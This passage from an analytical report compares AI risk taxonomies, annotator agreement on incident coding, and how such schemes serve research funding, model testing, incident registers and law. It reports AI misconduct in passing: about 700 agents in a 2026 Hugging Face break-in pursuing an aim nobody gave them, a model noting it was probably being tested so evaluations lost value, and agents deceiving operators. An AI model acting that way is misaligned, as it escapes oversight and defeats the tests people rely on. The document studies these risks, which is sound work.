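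*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, records what happened separately from how it happened, so a single category doesn't have to cover both. One of its cases is a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. The study classifies the harm as loss of life and the main failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design.

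The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit Stamos's scheme well. He puts existential and alignment problems years to decades away, but in July 2026 the agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. In DeepMind's scheme, the break-in fits better under misalignment than structural risk, even though about 700 agents took part, because nearly all of them ran the same model and better alignment of that model might have prevented the attack.

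Even the deepfake, which looks easy to classify, doesn't fit the taxonomy well. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* also includes a 2023 case in which students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of their female classmates into nude images. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent. Customers of an app sold for undressing people in photographs are using it as intended, so the harm isn't misuse by this definition. It doesn't fit well into the other three areas either. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard for its users would have protected them.

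### Do different people sort the same way?

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally tested whether outsiders can use their taxonomies consistently. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, provides some evidence. Its researchers sorted passages from company documents into the 24 kinds of risk, and could give a passage more than one label. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two people share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one person chooses fraud and privacy and the other only fraud, the index is 1/2.

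Average agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so roughly half the labels matched. Agreement between a language model and the people was slightly higher, at 0.51 to 0.76. People also disagreed about whether a passage mentioned any AI risk at all. Pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Incident reports are closer to what a register would contain. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two researchers independently coded the incidents, and the team measured their agreement on a random sample of 150 using Krippendorff's alpha. The score was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and draw only tentative ones from scores between 0.67 and 0.80. The coders disagreed most where the boundaries between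 categories are contested, such as between improper and malicious use. That distinction depends on what a person intended, so any scheme that divides harms by intent, including DeepMind's, could have the same problem.

Other studies have found similar levels of agreement, though they used different measures and small samples. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of the paper's authors applied the taxonomy to five incidents, and their agreement averaged 0.71. They disagreed most about the harm. Two of them had much less background in the subject than the third, and the paper concludes that coders need guidelines. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.56 when people judged whether incidents matched a topic on injuries from self-driving vehicles, and 0.68 for a topic on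 chatbots.

Editors of the AI Incident Database have met the same difficulty. One taxonomy they use is partly meant to reduce differences between annotators, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still lists those differences among the main challenges.

None of these studies tested the two-way split or the schemes of Bengio, Shah and Stamos. Someone could easily do so by giving twenty people the same fifty incident reports, asking them to use each scheme in turn and comparing the results. Until then, nobody should read much into a small change in the number of incidents in a category, particularly if different people did the coding.

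### Schemes for research

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published an influential early taxonomy that divided machine-learning safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. The last category included using AI to improve defences against cyberattacks. More recent taxonomies have kept much of this but arrange it differently.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combined several earlier frameworks, including one by Hendrycks and the repository of Slattery and colleagues. The original version had three areas, which follow the life of a system. *Risk assessment* measures how likely and severe a harm might be. *Development* covers methods for building a trustworthy system before release, and *control* covers monitoring and intervention afterwards.

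In the 2026 version, Casper and Mindermann add a fourth area, *societal resilience*, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. Research on resilience includes ways to patch vulnerable software quickly or share reports of serious incidents.

This scheme has no category for takeover or for chatbot output, but Casper and Mindermann provide an index that leads from seven subjects of policy to the relevant research. For biological and chemical weapons, they recommend research in three of the four areas:

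- studies of how much a model increases an attacker's abilities (risk assessment);
- filters that keep dangerous material out of training data, and ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models that anyone can download (development);
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA (societal resilience).

Filters on training data also appear under child safety, where they are meant to remove images of sexual abuse. A taxonomy organised by method would list this research once, but one organised by harm would list it twice, and two funders might then pay for it separately or each assume that the other was paying.

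The index also roughly shows how much research on takeover overlaps with other work. Casper and Mindermann list six sections of their agenda under loss of control. Three of these also appear under the safety of AI agents in the economy, but only one, on monitoring AI systems across society, appears under child safety. Research on takeover therefore seems to overlap a good deal with making commercial agents reliable, and much less with preventing abusive images. The evidence is limited because each entry lists only the most urgent priorities. For example, nothing from the chapter on development appears under loss of control, although teaching a model the right goals is part of developing it.

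*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, maps the field in finer detail by listing individual research agendas, each a line of work with its own aim and papers. Its authors call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

Readers can browse the website of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* by type of work. Its evaluations branch lists 34 papers that test models' general capabilities, 13 on whether models can carry out long tasks by themselves, 11 on whether they understand their own situation, and 6 on weapons of mass destruction.

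Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* groups the same agendas by the problems they might help to solve, using a list by a researcher known as davidad. It places 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values, and only 6 under the concern that a system with almost any goal has reasons to resist being shut down or changed. The counts don't measure how much money or talent each agenda has, and some problems may attract few researchers because nobody has a promising idea, so a funder can't tell from the counts alone whether the second problem needs more attention. The list also reflects one view of the field, which the website calls "orthodox", so it is a better guide for people who share that view.

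### Which schemes will last?

DeepMind's four areas should last fairly well because they don't depend on what AI systems can do. Misuse is the same category whether a person misuses a chatbot, an agent or a robot. Shah and colleagues avoided categories like "cyberattacks" because they wanted to group harms that need similar defences, which also means that a new kind of attack doesn't require a new category. Their defences may become outdated sooner than their categories, since Shah and colleagues leave some problems for later research, including superintelligence and models whose goals change while they are in use.

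The seven domains of Slattery and colleagues have stayed the same while the repository has grown from more than 700 risks, the figure given in Stamos's lecture, to 1,725 in the current version. This is partly because a domain like "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is broad enough to cover almost anything a machine does wrong. Narrower categories are more likely to need revision as new risks emerge. Only 7% of the documents in the collection considered risks from interactions between many AI systems, and the behaviour of the agents at Hugging Face has since shown why more of them should have.

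Dates become outdated fastest, as Stamos's timeline did, but lists of remedies also need frequent revision. *When AI Fails, What Works* (2026) tests a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents against thousands of records of what people did. Of the 23,994 labels assigned, 9,629 (about 40%) belonged to subcategories that the original taxonomy didn't have. If people who set out to list the remedies missed this many, a scheme that ties each harm to one fixed remedy probably won't last long.

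### Choosing a scheme for the job

The Singapore agenda, with its index, is the most useful scheme for research funding. A foundation worried about biological weapons can look up the subject, see which research might help and notice that another foundation already funds some of it because of child safety. The foundation would need to add some subjects, since the agenda leaves out policy research and specialised systems, which would include most lending software. The more detailed map in the *Shallow review* is better for finding the people who work on a technical problem.

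DeepMind's distinction between misuse and misalignment is the best starting point for testing models, because the two call for different tests. To test for misuse, the tester poses as a criminal and tries to get the model to help. To test for misalignment, the tester gives the model ordinary work and a chance to break a rule, then watches what it does.

Shah and colleagues add that one can look for misalignment by examining the model itself, but the other three kinds of harm also depend on where people use it. In practice, examining the model is becoming harder. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results weren't reliable evidence about the model's alignment. A developer who tested only for misuse might never discover this problem.

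Incident registers should record the harm and its cause separately. The two taxonomies of Slattery and colleagues work well for this, as long as the register also records severity, which they leave out. In 2025, for example, an AI system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. This incident fits neither side of the two-way split. In the repository's terms, the domain is an unreliable system, and the cause is an AI system that did unintended harm after deployment.

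Even that description omits the setting. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the software's error was ordinary, and the harm became serious because the school's procedure sent armed officers before anyone had checked the alert. A register that recorded only the software's failure would lead people to improve the detector and leave the procedure unchanged. The register should therefore also describe the setting, and two people should code each incident.

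None of these schemes is enough for a law, which has to specify who must do what, and when. "Misalignment" would be hard to apply in court if it depended on a machine's knowledge. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems largely by their use, and a company can find out which of the Act's rules apply to it without a theory of its model's goals. In Stamos's summary, the Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for a third group and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. It also has rules for general-purpose models, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ operations to train it.

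Lawmakers can still use the taxonomies as checklists. A committee could go through the 24 kinds of risk and ask whether any existing law covers each one. But it should be careful about borrowing terms. Bengio and colleagues point out that "systemic risk" in the AI Act refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas they use it for the effects of widespread deployment. Their definition includes mass unemployment but excludes a chatbot's help with a pandemic weapon.

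Stamos's scheme, which sorts harms by who causes them, is the easiest to explain to the public. Most people already know the difference between a machine acting on its own, an accident, a criminal using a new tool and a social change that nobody planned. The scheme would be better without the dates. The three categories of Bengio and colleagues are even simpler, but "malfunction" makes an agent that deceives its operators sound like an ordinary equipment fault, and readers who have heard about biased software will wonder where it fits.

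The two-way split still has some uses. It is a reasonable first way to assign people to tasks, because companies already have trust and safety staff who are good at stopping abuse and alignment researchers who study whether models have unintended goals. A funder can also use it to check a portfolio. Research directly about takeover made up a tiny share of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, and a funder who saw only a total for "AI safety" might assume it was much larger.

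Separating what an AI says from what it does is probably most useful for questioning safety claims. When a company announces that its new agent is "safe", a customer can ask whether the tests covered what the agent will say or what it does when a rule gets in the way of its task. A good answer about what it says doesn't replace an answer about what it does, and the customer can ask about both without knowing any of the seven domains.
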